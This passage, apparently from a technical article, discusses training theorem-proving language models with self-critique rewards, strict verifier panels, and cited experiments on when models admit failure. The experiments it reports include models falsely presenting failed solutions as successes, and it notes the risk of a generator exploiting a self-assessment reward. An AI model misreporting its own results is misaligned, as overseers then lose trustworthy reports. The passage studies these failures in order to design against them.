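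These rates come from difficult, high-scoring proofs and a strict rule that counts one doubtful judgment out of eight as a rejection. Depending on how much the eight judgments agreed, a single judgment by the trained model rejected somewhere between 12 and 64 percent of the correct proofs. Even so, the shift resembles the false confessions described earlier, and it happened in training that gave no reward for calling a proof wrong. If a generator reports flaws too readily, the self-assessment reward may therefore not be the cause.

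Strictness helped in the competition because the system stops searching for a better proof once it accepts a flawed one, whereas a correct proof that it rejects usually stays among the top candidates and can still be submitted. When Moshkov and colleagues lowered the requirement from 16 to 14 full marks, the share of incorrect proofs accepted rose from 1.1 to 17.0 percent.

Unanimity could not remove errors that all the judges shared. One accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument and reached a conclusion that a counterexample refutes, yet all three versions had given it full marks in all eight judgments. The outside jury noticed the mistake and gave the proof 0 points.

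The outside jury also overscored the proofs for the olympiad's Problems 3 and 6. Both the jury and the system's own verifier put the total at about 32 points, which means they gave these two proofs about four points together, while the official graders gave two. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that model judges share. The error was modest, and the search on both problems continued until the time limit, which suggests that the strict panel never accepted either proof. But three judges from three other companies made the same mistake as NVIDIA's models, so a verifier from another model family would not necessarily have corrected it.

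### What happens to honesty that earns no reward

A zero weight removes the incentive for both dishonest and honest self-critiques, but training still affects them because ordinary GRPO assigns a response's advantage to every word in it. Suppose four of eight proofs are correct, and the generator honestly scores those 1 and the four failures 0. With the proof reward alone and no division by the standard deviation, the correct responses have an advantage of +0.5 and the failures −0.5. Training therefore makes the admissions of failure less likely, along with the failed proofs. A failed proof with a false claim of success would also have received −0.5, so honesty brings no benefit to offset this.

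In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured what can happen to a model's admissions of failure under such a reward. They used an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first used examples to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to report its failures, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated this training 20 times.

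The 20 models were about equally good at the puzzle, solving between 34 and 49 percent of the problems, but they admitted anywhere from 26 to 90 percent of their failures. On average they admitted 63 percent, compared with 68 percent before reinforcement learning, and half of the models admitted more than they had at the start. Training without a reward for honesty made honesty unpredictable rather than steadily reducing it. Changes as small as the order in which the computer added numbers could shift the share of failures admitted from 19 to 85 percent.

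Larger models varied too, although their success rates also varied more. Across 19 runs of models with 7 billion parameters, the share of failures falsely presented as successes ranged from 2 to 59 percent. These results all come from puzzles whose answers are easy to check. They also count only what models wrote after failing, so a model that confessed to failure after every attempt would have scored perfectly. NVIDIA has not published its trained model's self-scores. They could have become too harsh, as the model's verdicts on proofs did, or too generous, as we would expect from the arithmetic of GRPO.

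Feng and colleagues also shielded the admissions from the reward for solving the puzzle, which is half of what separation does. In three pairs of runs, this raised the share of admitted failures by 19 percentage points on average, but larger experiments did not show that it reliably made the runs more alike. Apparently, the training must specify when the model should admit a failure as well as stop discouraging honesty. A control experiment with a neutral phrase also suggests this. When no rule governed the phrase's use, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 percent across runs. When the model had learned to use the phrase after one marker and omit it after another, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

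A third design gives no reward for honesty. Feng and colleagues instead penalized drift from the starting model, but only on failed responses in the proper format. This made the rate of admissions much more consistent. It lowered success rates in the models with 1.5 billion parameters, while those with 7 billion improved slightly. In proof training, such a penalty would preserve the generator's initial habits of self-assessment. It would therefore suit a generator that begins as a well-trained verifier better than one that starts out overconfident, though it would also preserve the verifier's blind spots.

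### What each design gives up

The joint reward encourages the generator to check its work while writing the proof. Its reasoning comes before both the proof and the self-critique, so reasoning that uncovers a gap can be rewarded through the self-critique even when the generator cannot close the gap. With separate rewards, that reasoning is rewarded only through the proof. If every attempt at a problem fails, the proof reward is the same for all of them, and training reinforces only the checking that the generator does afterwards, for the confession. Confessions also require a second output and a second judge for every answer used in training, and they report faults without correcting them.

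NVIDIA's design gives up a trustworthy self-score, which matters most to someone who has one proof and no panel of judges. Suppose 40 percent of a generator's proofs are correct, and its self-critique catches 70 percent of the flawed ones while wrongly faulting 10 percent of the correct ones. Two thirds of the proofs it scores 1 are then correct. If the self-score carries no information, a proof scored 1 is only 40 percent likely to be correct. An automatic system without a verifier would also lose its signal for when to stop revising.

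The loss is smaller for anyone who can run the model again with a verification prompt, as NVIDIA did. This takes more computation, and under the eight-judgment rule the trained model would have discarded most of the correct proofs in the audit. But a separate check does not require a reward that the generator could exploit while learning to write proofs. DeepSeek also used separate checks in its long searches.

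A designer who needs both strong proofs and usable self-scores could train for each in turn. The designer would first train the generator on the proof reward alone, then freeze it and train an adapter to match expert grades of its proofs. The frozen generator could not learn to plant flaws or choose proofs that are easier to assess. The adapter could still learn to report flaws too often or to hedge, but the designer could correct that by retraining the adapter alone.
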